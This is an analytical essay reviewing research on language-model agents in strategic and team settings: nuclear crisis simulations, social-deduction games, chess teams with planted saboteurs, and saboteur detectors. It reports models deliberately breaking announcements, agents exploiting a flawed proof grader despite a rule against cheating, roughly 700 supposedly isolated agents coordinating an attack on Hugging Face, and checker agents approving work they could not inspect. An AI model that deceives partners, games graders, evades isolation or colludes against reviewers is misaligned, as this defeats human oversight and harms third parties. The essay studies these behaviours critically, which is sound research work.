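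Payne sorted the turns by how aggressive the action was, which makes the high-stakes result harder to interpret. An action near the top of the scale can exceed many possible signals, while one near the bottom can exceed few, so even a player that chose its signals and actions at random would exceed its signals more often at the top. Such a player wouldn't match its signals 84% of the time at the bottom, though, so the evidence for Claude's reliability at low stakes is stronger than the evidence for its deliberate deception at high stakes.

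The other problem is the timing of the signals. Payne writes that each side sees the other's signal only after both have acted, but elsewhere describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the first description is right, a false signal couldn't mislead anybody about the action it described. It could only affect the player's reputation, which suffers if the player regularly goes further than it signaled.

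### Naming the danger and forecasting restraint

The models' worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude had 3.98 of the 5 points of territory it needed by turn 11. Claude thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening because it had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, but also wrote that "desperation may override those constraints". Claude then forecast a nuclear demonstration, scored at 250. GPT-5.2 instead issued a strategic nuclear threat, scored at 850, and won the game.

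Gemini made similar mistakes in two games against GPT-5.2. On the last turn of one, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's actions often didn't match its statements and forecast a maximum conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. In the other, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of crying wolf "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning. In both games, an accident then turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war.

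Payne concludes that the models recognized the danger but couldn't work it into their forecasts. The first two examples support this conclusion. The third supports it less strongly, because a final warning is still a threat. Gemini's forecast was close to what GPT-5.2 chose, and the accident accounts for much of the forecast's error.

The models may also look more inconsistent than they were because each forecast had to name a single action. If a model assigns a 30% probability to a strike, restraint is still its best single forecast, and mentioning the danger doesn't contradict that forecast. Researchers would learn more by asking for the probability of a strike and then checking whether the model prepares for one.

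Still, the models seem to have given GPT-5.2's past behavior too much weight and the deadline too little. GPT-5.2 had held back for most of each game, but a player about to lose on the last turn has no later rounds in which to benefit from restraint. An agent that predicted behavior from incentives, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, would have expected past behavior to become a poor guide at that point.

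It is less clear that GPT-5.2 planned these surprises, and Payne leaves open whether the pattern was intentional. He describes the model as exploiting a reputation for restraint that it had built over 18 turns, but on the turn of the tactical strikes, it signaled 725 and chose 725. The action carried out differed from the signal only because of the accident.

GPT-5.2 made a different mistake about Claude. When Claude repeatedly escalated further than it had signaled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", writing that Claude either misjudged how others would interpret its choices or couldn't control its escalation. Payne calls this projection. In his view, GPT-5.2 valued consistency and so didn't consider that an opponent might break its word on purpose.

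Because accidents happened in this game, it was reasonable at first to assume that Claude had exceeded its signals by accident. But accidents affected at most 15% of nuclear-level actions, while Claude exceeded its signals in 70% of its middle-level actions. Suppose GPT-5.2 started out 90% sure that Claude exceeded its signals only by accident. By Bayes' rule, one breach should have lowered that confidence to 66%, a second to 29% and a third to 8%.

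GPT-5.2 misread its opponents' motives, but it could still have predicted their behavior. An opponent that can't control its escalation will again act more aggressively than it signals, just as a deceitful one will. GPT-5.2 should have predicted more aggression in either case, but it kept underestimating its opponents.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, such as a struggle for a regime's survival or a fear of being struck first, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in the first-strike scenario, which hints that expecting an attack can cause one. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested.

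### Retaliation and the opponent's strategy

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) had earlier tested models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first six, models from OpenAI and Google played against ten hand-written strategies, including tit for tat. In the last, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against one another and only one of the ten, a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer its opponent's strategy. After each phase, strategies gained or lost copies depending on how well they had scored.

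After each round, the match ended with a known probability of 10%, 25% or 75%. This gives the next round a weight of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, and only 0.25 is below the cooperation threshold of 0.5.

The models gave a written reason for each of their almost 32,000 moves. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly in hostile surroundings. Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to restore cooperation after an opponent had exploited it. The written reasons often included guesses about the opponent's strategy and the length of the match. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning helped determine the moves.

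One example shows how misjudging an opponent's strategy can prolong retaliation. In a match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini faced generous tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move but forgives one defection in ten. This opponent cooperated once and defected twice in the first three rounds. Gemini predicted that it would probably defect again, so it defected in the fourth round.

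Generous tit for tat defects only in reply to a defection, so Gemini must have defected in the first two rounds, and it mistook the retaliation for hostility. If it had also defected in the third round, cooperating for the rest of the match would have earned it about 9.3 points on average, compared with about 5.6 for continuing to defect.

In this example, Gemini's next move fits its description of its opponent, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. An experimenter could test this by giving a model the same history with different evidence about the opponent's strategy. If the model retaliated less against an opponent known to forgive than against one known to hold grudges, its view of the opponent would be affecting its moves.

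### Broken announcements

In Payne's crisis game, the model could signal one thing and do another, but it had only one opponent. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents. In each of ten rounds, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move, received the others' announcements and then acted. It then rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and saw those ratings when planning the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

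How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. In groups where every player was the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in one where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort. Claude broke none in the effort game and 61.9% in one where somebody had to volunteer to accept a smaller reward for the group's benefit. Llama ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in a game about going to a bar that is fun only when it isn't crowded. A model's honesty in one game is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

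When models broke their announcements, they had usually planned privately to do so. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of broken announcements followed a plan to say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its broken announcements followed such a plan.

The procedure probably encouraged planning, because each agent was asked separately what it would do and what it would say, told to maximize its own outcome, and shown its plan again just before it acted. Shi and colleagues caution that the model's written plans may not reflect what went on inside it.

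An agent can break its announcement without betraying anyone. In the restaurant game, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. Each gets 3 points if everybody orders the cheap dish and 2 if nobody does. Whatever the others order, ordering the expensive dish raises a diner's own score by 3.8 points and lowers each of the others' scores by 1.2. GPT-5.2 agents generally ordered the expensive dish and got 2 points each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but this harmed nobody because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points.

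A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points when it played with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Both gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama took announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as statements that might mean nothing. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made Llama's results worse.

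However, the payoffs suggest that Llama did not act with complete trust. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, these averages mean that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. With other Llama agents, it ordered the cheap dish almost every time. It seems to have partly protected itself, but not enough to avoid a loss.

When Claude joined GPT-5.2 agents, no agent was exploited. At first both models announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, but their payoffs stayed at 2 points throughout. The trust scores measured how well an announcement predicted the order, so a high score didn't mean that an agent was willing to cooperate.

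### Finding the impostor by talking

In these games, each agent learned afterwards exactly what the others had done. Betrayal is harder to detect in hidden-role games because players have to judge claims they can't fully check. In *Among Us*, most players are crewmates who complete tasks on a spaceship, while one or more impostors pretend to work and kill them. When somebody finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject.

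Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games, each with four to eight copies of Llama 3.2. Impostors won substantially more often than crews. They rarely lied outright and mostly gave vague answers, especially when other players pressed them, but being vague seldom helped them win. Longer discussions didn't help the crew. Crews that ejected more players won more often, partly because the rules let a crew win by ejecting every impostor.

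A win is poor evidence that an impostor deceived anybody, because the impostor may have hidden until time ran out or the crew may have voted badly. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, tried to separate the skills involved by asking players whom they suspected before and after each discussion. The benchmark, AmongUs-X, covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games.

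When different models played each other, crewmates' ratings based on wins had a correlation of 0.81 with their skill at detection, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. For impostors, the correlation between rating and skill at deception was only 0.22. In games between copies of the same model, all 21 models scored below zero on a measure of deceptive efficacy. This suggests that impostors' wins did not come from talking their way out of suspicion.

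Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier work in which reasoning models were better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Mirakhor found that larger open models were better at detecting deception but no better at deceiving. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier work uses an Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses.

Mirakhor also reports that models that were good at finding impostors tended to survive less well as impostors. This doesn't establish a trade-off between the two skills, because a model that is good at finding impostors has to hide from equally good detectors when it plays against copies of itself.

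To run these tests, Mirakhor first had to reduce errors that look like lies. Models often claimed to have been in rooms they had never visited, which other players might reasonably take for a false alibi. Mirakhor reduced these errors by keeping a structured record of what each player had seen and checking statements before the others heard them. The check alone cut such errors among crewmates from 26.3% to 7.8%. Without the benchmark's staged debate, the crew's accuracy in ejecting impostors fell by 21.6 percentage points.

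The benchmark also gave impostors an alibi and a choice of three lies, so it doesn't measure how well a model invents a cover story. Its results suggest that many detection failures may come more from muddled evidence than from clever opponents.

### Training a detector

DeepRole inferred which Avalon players were evil without reading the chat. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to use the chat as well. They simplified the game to three good players and two evil ones, with no Merlin or Assassin, and let every proposed mission go ahead. One good player was the Investigator, who had to name the two evil players among the other four. Mission results alone were enough to identify them in only 12 of the 250 games, so the Investigator had to rely mostly on what the players said.

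Language models wrote nearly all of the dialogue. The designers assigned each player one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence or accusing the accuser, and a level of skill in using it. For each round, another model wrote out the Investigator's reasoning in a fixed order:

1. the case for each player being good, and the case for being evil;
2. a level of suspicion;
3. what that player probably believes;
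4. for strong suspects, what they want the Investigator to believe, a second-order question.

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games. They then tested it on the remaining 25, counting a game as solved if the detector named exactly the two evil players when it ended:

| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 4 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, with the better of two prompts | 12 |
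| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Best trained Qwen3-8B | 18 |

It is impressive for such a small model to match Claude Opus 5.5, but with 25 games a difference of two or three could easily be luck. The best version also came from a single training run.

The results were less encouraging on 20 games that people had played. The detector had to pick the two evil players out of five, so random guessing would solve about two games. The best trained detector solved 7, while the untrained model solved 8 with one prompt and 4 with the other. Training didn't reliably improve the final verdict, but it did improve round-by-round judgements, as measured by a score that falls when a detector misses an evil player or accuses a good one.

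One likely reason is that the detector learned how a language model writes dialogue for a liar. Skilled evil players were designed to use different tactics from good ones, which gave the detector a contrast that real liars try to avoid. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic dialogue may lack the hesitation and emotion of human deception. Every version they trained included second-order reasoning, so the results don't show whether it helped. In one set of runs, rewarding the detector more directly for suspecting the right players raised its success from 33% to 64%.

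All of these players also knew that somebody was working against them. Agents rarely have that information in ordinary work, and warning a team that it contains an impostor has drawbacks.

### Promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, researchers can compare what players say with what they then do. Unlike in Avalon, any player can turn on any other. The game is set in Europe before the First World War, and each of the seven players controls one power. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so players can build more units as they gain centres.

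After each season's negotiations, the players reveal their secret orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can also carry armies across the sea. Only one unit can occupy a province, and all units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support to succeed. Players often have to get that support from another player, and no rule requires players to keep their promises.

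Suppose France wants to move an army from Burgundy into Munich, where Germany has an army. One army can't dislodge another alone, so France needs support. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, next to Munich, and promises to support the attack. If it does, France attacks with a strength of two and takes the province. The attack fails if Italy withholds its support, and Italy could do more damage by also using an army in Piedmont to take Marseilles, which France left empty because it trusted the alliance.

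Before writing its orders, France can compare what Italy would gain by keeping its promise with what it would gain by breaking it. Helping France take Munich would weaken Germany but strengthen Italy's neighbour, while taking Marseilles would give Italy a supply centre. If Italy would gain much more by breaking the promise, France has reason to be suspicious, however friendly the message. France could leave a unit in Marseilles or ask Italy to move its army away from the border first. A detector could combine this calculation with the wording of the messages. Wording alone gave Niculae and colleagues' classifier only a small advantage over chance.

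A large gain from betrayal doesn't prove that a promise is false. In Diplomacy, Italy may keep a promise to France because it wants French help for many more seasons. It may also promise in good faith and change its mind after talking to Germany, and its orders alone won't show whether it was lying from the start. Language models already play the game well enough to make this a practical problem. Payne notes that research on such players found both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive.

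### Theory of mind or familiar games

When a model correctly predicts a bluff, it may have worked out what its opponent wants and believes, or it may have recognized a situation common in its training text. The prisoner's dilemma and Cold War strategy have large literatures, and players of hidden-role games have published plenty of advice. According to Payne and Alloui-Cros, some researchers claim that theory of mind emerged in language models without specific training, while others think memorized material explains much of the models' performance.

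Payne and Alloui-Cros favour reasoning as the explanation for how the models played, arguing that no memorized answer would have told a model how to win. They made their tournaments unpredictable, with random opponents and matches that could end at any time, and they included contests between language models that the existing literature couldn't have described. Models given identical prompts also played in different styles.

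This rules out the possibility that the models recalled a particular match, but they could still have recalled a general rule. Tit for tat works against unfamiliar opponents, and a rule like "defect when few rounds are likely to remain" requires no memory of the tournament at hand. Differences in style could also come from what each company trained its models on and rewarded.

Payne argues that historical cues can't have determined how the models played the nuclear crisis, because three models with the same cues behaved so differently and often departed from Cold War patterns. But the simulation gave the models a good deal of help in reasoning about their opponents. It described one leader to himself as unpredictable and cunning, and to the other side as erratic. It also required every model, on every turn, to judge how well its opponent could predict it. The models' reasoning about other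 minds was therefore less spontaneous than Payne suggests, although what they wrote still had to fit the events of each game.

Recall and reasoning can also work together. A person who has read many spy novels may draw on them to interpret a colleague's odd behaviour. Payne and Alloui-Cros mention research suggesting that memorization may be a necessary step towards general skill. This leaves open how well the skill works without familiar clues.

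Researchers could test these two explanations by changing the game. They could rename the moves of the prisoner's dilemma and alter the payoffs so that tit for tat is a bad strategy, or design a hidden-role game in which traitors benefit from telling the truth. A model that tracks what others know and want should adjust, whereas one that relies on familiar patterns should keep making the familiar move. The weak transfer from AVCORP's synthetic games to human ones looks more like reliance on familiar patterns, at least for small models after this kind of training.

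Which explanation is right matters when a partner tries something new, because a model that relies on recall may then make a confident but wrong forecast. In familiar situations, someone who only needs a forecast may not need to know.

### What does the model believe?

The dispute is hard to settle partly because researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly. They can read the reasons it gives, ask it what it believes or watch what it does, and the results don't always match.

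Payne designed his simulation so that a model wrote an assessment, then a forecast, and received both before choosing an action. It therefore couldn't invent the forecast afterwards to justify its decision. Some evidence suggests that the reasoning mattered. For instance, Claude wrote that it would stop short of all-out war, and it always did. But in open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was losing it the game and then showed more restraint. Payne treats this as evidence that trained habits can override a model's stated reasoning.

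The fact that a forecast comes before an action doesn't prove that it influenced the action. A researcher could test this by replacing Gemini's forecast of restraint with a forecast of a nuclear strike and leaving everything else unchanged. If Gemini still acted the same way, the written forecast probably had little effect on its decision.

Beliefs are easier to check when they are expressed as numbers. Mirakhor used both the probabilities that players stated and the probabilities that the model assigned internally to possible answers. The beliefs were well calibrated: when players put a 70% probability on something, it was true about 70% of the time. This is evidence that an agent correctly predicts who will betray it. It doesn't show that the same beliefs guided the player's vote. Asking a player for a suspect before a discussion may also lead it to form a suspicion it wouldn't otherwise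 have had.

Observing behaviour avoids relying on unreliable reports, but behaviour can be ambiguous. When the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish among diners who kept cheating it, it may have believed their announcements, or it may equally have expected them to cheat and ordered cheaply out of habit. Ward and colleagues' method would help to separate these explanations. Applied here, it would mean running the round again with the others' orders revealed in advance. If Llama then switched to the expensive dish, it had probably been misled by the announcements.

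## Suspicion and policing inside teams of AI agents

Players of a hidden-role game already know that somebody is working against them, but whoever runs an ordinary team has to decide whether to warn its members that one of them may be a saboteur. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), a study from Ghent University, measured the effect of such a warning in a task where every decision has a known cost.

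### A chess team with a saboteur

The task was chess. Four copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro played as one team against Stockfish, a chess program that the researchers had limited to about the strength of a national-level player. Each turn went as follows:

1. Stockfish offered the team up to four legal moves of different quality, without revealing which was which.
2. Each agent analysed one of the moves and graded it.
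3. Each agent read all four analyses and recommended a move.
4. The agents voted, and the team played the winning move.

The agents had no memory of earlier turns. At the end, Stockfish scored the position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with a positive score meaning the team was ahead. The team played 20 games under each condition, using the same 20 openings each time. The median score was 0 for a single Gemini agent and +198, or almost two pawns ahead, for four honest agents.

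In some games, one agent on each turn was a saboteur, which Le Mercier and colleagues call an "imposter". It first judged its move honestly in private. Then it told the team the opposite and invented reasons for it, argued for a weak move and voted for that move. The researchers refined these tactics through an automated search, which produced an early saboteur and a more damaging later one. To separate deception from incompetence, they also tested a team in which one agent was honest but bad at chess. The median scores were:

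| Team | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| One honest but weak player | +91 | +64 |
| One early saboteur | −116 | +72 |
| One later saboteur | −284.5 | +145 |

The agents were warned that one of them might be a saboteur. The warning made a team with no saboteur play worse by about 150 centipawns, or a pawn and a half. When there was a saboteur, the warned team did better by 188 centipawns against the early version of the saboteur and by 429.5 against the later one.

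Without a warning, the team lost 107 centipawns with the weak player and 314 with the early saboteur. The team could usually outvote a player who made honest mistakes, but it had more trouble with one who chose which mistakes to make.

### How likely a saboteur has to be

Whether the warning is worth giving depends on how common saboteurs are. Let q be the share of games that have one. Against the early saboteur, the warning gains 188 centipawns in those games and loses 151.5 in the others, so it pays on average if

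188q > 151.5(1 − q).

That requires q to be above 151.5/339.5, or about 45%. Against the later saboteur, the gain is 429.5 and the threshold is 151.5/581, or about 26%.

These figures are only an illustration, because the median of a mixed set of games isn't the weighted average of the separate medians. Mean scores do combine this way, and they give thresholds of 31% and 27%. All of these thresholds are far above the 5% rate of saboteurs in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. At that rate, warning the team before every game would lower its average score by about 91 centipawns, even if all the saboteurs were of the later kind.

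The calculation treats a centipawn lost to sabotage as no worse than one lost to distraction. In other kinds of work, a single act of sabotage could do far more harm than many small mistakes. If losses to a saboteur counted ten times as much, the 27% threshold would fall to about 3.5%.

The benefit of the warning is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the warned and unwarned teams didn't face quite the same saboteurs. In the early comparison, the warned team met a later generation of tactics. In the other comparison, both teams met the same 20 strategies, but the warned team's saboteur always started from a fairly good move that it could argue against, while the unwarned team's could start from any move. The warned team also resisted only slightly better, adopting 17.5% of the bad moves that the later saboteur recommended, compared with 19.7% for the unwarned team.

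It is similarly unclear whether the warning harmed honest teams. The warned team picked the best move slightly more often than the unwarned one (66.6% against 65.2%), but it also made more large errors. Le Mercier and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the two teams, but their test combines the final score, best moves and errors with the amount of thinking before each vote. The amount of thinking rose from 133 to 237 tokens (word fragments), which probably accounts for most of the result. They also write that awareness changed the team's deliberation but not its chess.

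### Accusing the innocent

In the transcripts, agents who had been warned of a possible saboteur assumed there was one and went looking for it. In one game without a saboteur, three honest agents accused different colleagues on the same turn. In another, three agents agreed that the weak player's errors were deliberate deception.

One agent even accused itself. It had wrongly claimed that a knight guarded a square, and had suggested a move that would have lost the queen for nothing. When it noticed this, it wrote, "Since I generated that absurd reasoning, I must have been the imposter". It had no instructions to deceive anybody.

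Language models often misread a chessboard, so honest agents make glaring mistakes too. In an unwarned team, one agent realized after reading a colleague's analysis that its own move would lose a rook, and it switched to a better one. A warned team can also explain such mistakes as betrayal, and these agents did so too readily. A line in the prompt was enough to make them over-suspicious, whereas Alon and colleagues' simulated receivers became over-suspicious by reasoning too deeply about their partners.

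Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that suspicion does less damage when agents can agree on whom to blame. Their evidence is that the warned team did slightly better with the weak player (+64) than without it (+46.5). But they treat differences of less than 100 centipawns as too small to matter, and the team's mean score was lower with the weak player (145) than without it (159). These games don't support the idea, though it may still be right.

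Agents have also turned on an innocent colleague in a much looser setting. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a sabotage game in the AI Village, a project where language models from several companies work together, each with its own computer and memory. Twelve agents had to build a role-playing game. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became saboteurs for the day, who had to slip references to eggs into the role-playing game. The others could call as many as four meetings a day and vote out a suspect until the next morning. The sabotage game had ended by 16 March 2026, the date of the next assignment in AI Digest's *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026).

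On the first day, GPT-5 had technical problems and said little, which made the others wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. It searched a script GPT-5 had written and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces. The other agents went along with this, and they voted GPT-5 out unanimously. GPT-5 apologized, although it had not been a saboteur on any day of the game.

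The agents were right to be wary. Twelve dice would produce an average of two saboteurs a day, and none on only about 11% of days. But any one agent had only a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur, and the evidence against GPT-5 should hardly have changed that. A search of a long script for anything resembling a word will probably find something, whoever wrote the script.

The unanimous vote added little to the first accusation, because the other agents followed it. The chess agents also tended to vote together. Across 4,644 turns with a saboteur, none of the three honest agents voted for the saboteur's move in 68.8% of turns, all three did in 25.4%, and they split in only 5.9%. When honest agents are this likely to agree, three votes may carry little more information than one.

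The Village did catch some real saboteurs. According to an AI-written summary on AI Digest, which may contain errors, an automated scanner flagged the word "omelet" in Claude Opus 4.5's code, and the team voted Opus 4.5 out within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. Claude Opus 4.6 did better by using a visual shape, which the text scanners couldn't detect. Tekofsky notes that incompetence can look like sabotage to more capable agents, which may be why the agents suspected clumsy teammates. The game was played only once, with roles assigned by chance, so we know that such mistakes happen, but not how often.

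### One report, five readings

Better information might reduce false accusations. Le Mercier and colleagues trained a small language model to read the agents' messages and estimate the probability that each agent was a saboteur. The model took no part in the discussion. In some games, every agent saw the estimates for its three teammates just before voting.

When all four agents were honest, the estimates were almost always 0.00, which was correct. Most agents didn't mention the report in their reasoning (9% did in unwarned teams and 31% in warned ones). Those that did interpreted it in at least five ways. The table gives the share of these agents' reasoning summaries that contained each interpretation. A summary could contain several or none.

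| How the agent read the zeros | Unwarned team | Warned team |
|---|---|---|
| No teammate is a saboteur (the intended meaning) | 28% | 14% |
| My teammates are good at chess | 29% | 25% |
| The numbers rate the moves | 15% | 9% |
| A zero marks a saboteur | 10% | 10% |
| I must be the saboteur | 1% | 13% |

Agents reached the last reading by elimination. Each agent's own estimate was missing from the report it saw, so an agent that was sure the team contained a saboteur concluded, after seeing three teammates cleared, that it must be the saboteur itself. The logic was sound, but the agent had assumed there was a saboteur when there only might have been one.

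An agent that takes the second reading confuses honesty with skill. This matters most when it disagrees with its teammates, since an honest majority can still be wrong. Agents that had recommended the best move against the majority abandoned it at the vote in 8 of 26 cases without the report and in 22 of 26 with it. The report's wording encouraged this, since it instructed agents to prefer the move backed by those the detector rated trustworthy. When the detector rates everyone trustworthy, that is the majority's move. In a later test with saboteurs, the researchers removed that instruction, but the team's final score didn't improve.

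A lone dissenter usually loses the vote anyway, so giving in did little harm to the team's play. But the honest team's median was +93 centipawns with the report and +198 without it. Most of the extra losses came from very bad moves, and the report can't have caused many of those. Of the 17 worst-quality moves that honest teams played in games with a report, 16 already had the most support before any agent saw it, so the gap may be largely luck. If luck can separate two sets of 20 games by about 100 centipawns, it may also explain part of the warning's apparent harm.

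### An outside judge

The researchers also tested whether an outside judge could identify the saboteurs. They first gave complete discussions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model the players used. It caught 52 of 132 saboteurs (39%), and 22 of its 74 accusations were against honest agents. It tended to clear agents that seemed to argue in good faith for a reasonable move, which is how a careful saboteur behaves. It also tended to accuse agents that changed their minds after reading their colleagues' analyses, although changing minds is the purpose of the discussion.

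The trained detector was much more selective. It flagged the later saboteur in only 34% of its turns, but it flagged an honest agent just once in 796 turns without a saboteur. Showing its estimates to the team raised the median from −284.5 to +30.5. The median was highest, at +262, when the program acted on the estimates automatically. If the detector put an agent's probability of being a saboteur above one half, the program removed that agent for the rest of the game without telling the others. Le Mercier and colleagues treat the resulting median as equivalent to the honest team's +198.

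A detector that misses two thirds of the saboteur's turns can still work well here, because one correct flag removes the saboteur for good. If each turn had a 34% chance of being flagged, a saboteur would have a 5% chance of surviving seven turns. The program removed the saboteur in 89% of games. (No whole number of games out of 20 gives 89%, so the figure seems to be based on fewer games.) Removal took seven decisions on average, compared with about three at a steady 34% chance, so some saboteurs were probably much harder to spot than others.

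Mistakes are permanent under this rule too. With one false flag in 796 turns, an honest team would lose a member in about 2.5% of 20-turn games. A detector that averaged one false flag every 20 turns would be a poor choice for this job, because most honest teams would lose a member in a game of that length.

The comparison is complicated because the same agent was the saboteur throughout the games with silent removal, while in most of the others the role moved to a random agent each turn. Researchers ran further tests to address this. When the saboteur stayed the same and the team saw each agent's highest estimate so far, the median was only +46.5. When the role moved and silent removal lasted one turn, it was −171.5. Lasting removal seems to have made the difference, since silence alone helped so little.

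Any detector also has to keep up with saboteurs that change their methods. A simple detector that looked for telltale pairs of words scored 0.99 out of 1 on familiar tactics, but only 0.02 on tactics that the automated search developed to avoid such detectors. The researchers' own detector could adjust to a new tactic from 20 labelled examples, which improved its accuracy on 43 of 62 tactics.

Le Mercier and colleagues also argue that agents should keep their suspicions out of the discussion, because a saboteur that reads them learns what gave it away. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The chess agents started each turn with no memory of the previous one, so a saboteur had little chance to learn from an accusation.

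All of these results come from one model and one task. The researchers chose Gemini because it was by far the best chess player of the eight model set-ups they tried, most of which lost badly to a much weaker Stockfish. They don't claim the results carry over to other tasks. It seems especially important that the chess agents could respond to a warning only by thinking longer and arguing more. A programmer might benefit more from the same warning because they can run extra tests.

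### Cheats and whistleblowers

Agents are better able to police one another when they have evidence they can check. In a case study that Google DeepMind published in September 2026, some agents had such evidence but no power to act on it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had meant to study how a large group of agents collaborates and were surprised by the cheating.

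One hundred agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board and send one another private messages. An automatic grader checked each submission. When it accepted one, the system added the file to a library that every agent could read and closed the problem to all other agents. The instructions forbade cheating and stated that any attempt to bypass the grader would earn no credit.

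The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. One agent then discovered that the grader would accept certain files that didn't prove what they were supposed to. Others found these files in the library and copied the method. About 27 minutes later, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Clark, in *Import AI 472*, describes the four groups into which the researchers sorted the agents:

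- 9 exploiters ignored the rule and used the flaw.
- 5 converts hesitated at first, then cheated as well.
- 24 whistleblowers refused to cheat and raised the alarm in some way.
- 62 agents never noticed anything, because the problems ran out so quickly.

The converts' reasoning is a small example of forecasting from conduct and incentives. They saw fraudulent files enter the library without any penalty, and one concluded that the threat in the instructions was "a bluff". They also saw that honest work was no longer rewarded, since a cheat could close a problem while an honest agent was still working on it. Apart from the rule itself, the threat had been the only reason to expect other agents to stay honest, and it stopped being one once agents saw that nobody was enforcing it.

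Even so, the whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14, and nobody had asked them to police anything. One looked through the library after losing a hard problem, worked out what had happened, and warned three colleagues privately. It also filed formal complaints and stopped working in protest. Another built a test file, confirmed that the flaw was real, chose not to use it, and posted a public warning before leaving. Several suggested sensible repairs to the grader. The whistleblowers began with a suspicious file that anybody could inspect, which the warned chess agents did not have.

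The whistleblowers didn't stop the cheating. According to *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), they couldn't remove a fraudulent proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty. They could send complaints through a feedback channel, but nobody read it during the run. Their protests may have helped the cheats a little, because an honest agent that stops working leaves more of the problems to the other agents.

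The researchers advise against cutting off communication, because the library that spread the method also let honest agents discover it. They instead recommend building in ways to settle disputes and sanctions that start small and grow.

It is encouraging that so many agents objected, but one whistleblower guessed that the exercise was a test of the agents' alignment, and an agent that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The groups also overlap somewhat, since some converts used the flaw but also reported it and suggested repairs. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, but all the agents used one model, and the proportions could be quite different with another.

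### Checkers that approve each other's work

Agents can also work well together at the expense of the people who instructed them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that a group of agents may lack safety properties that its members have. OpenAI meant to isolate about 1,200 of its agents from one another in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

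Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, of Stanford University and Georgia Tech, studied a milder case in which two agents check each other's work. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes the set-up. Each pair did ten tasks in a row, such as testing code or querying a database. The rule was that an agent could approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete log of what the partner had done. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but a message could hold only 200 and an agent could send at most 1,000 characters per task, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything.

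The reward, however, favored approving the work. Agents earned points for accurate verdicts, and the work was correct 85% to 94% of the time. At 10 points per accurate verdict, an agent that approved everything would average 8.5 to 9.4 points per verdict, while one that rejected everything would average 0.6 to 1.5.

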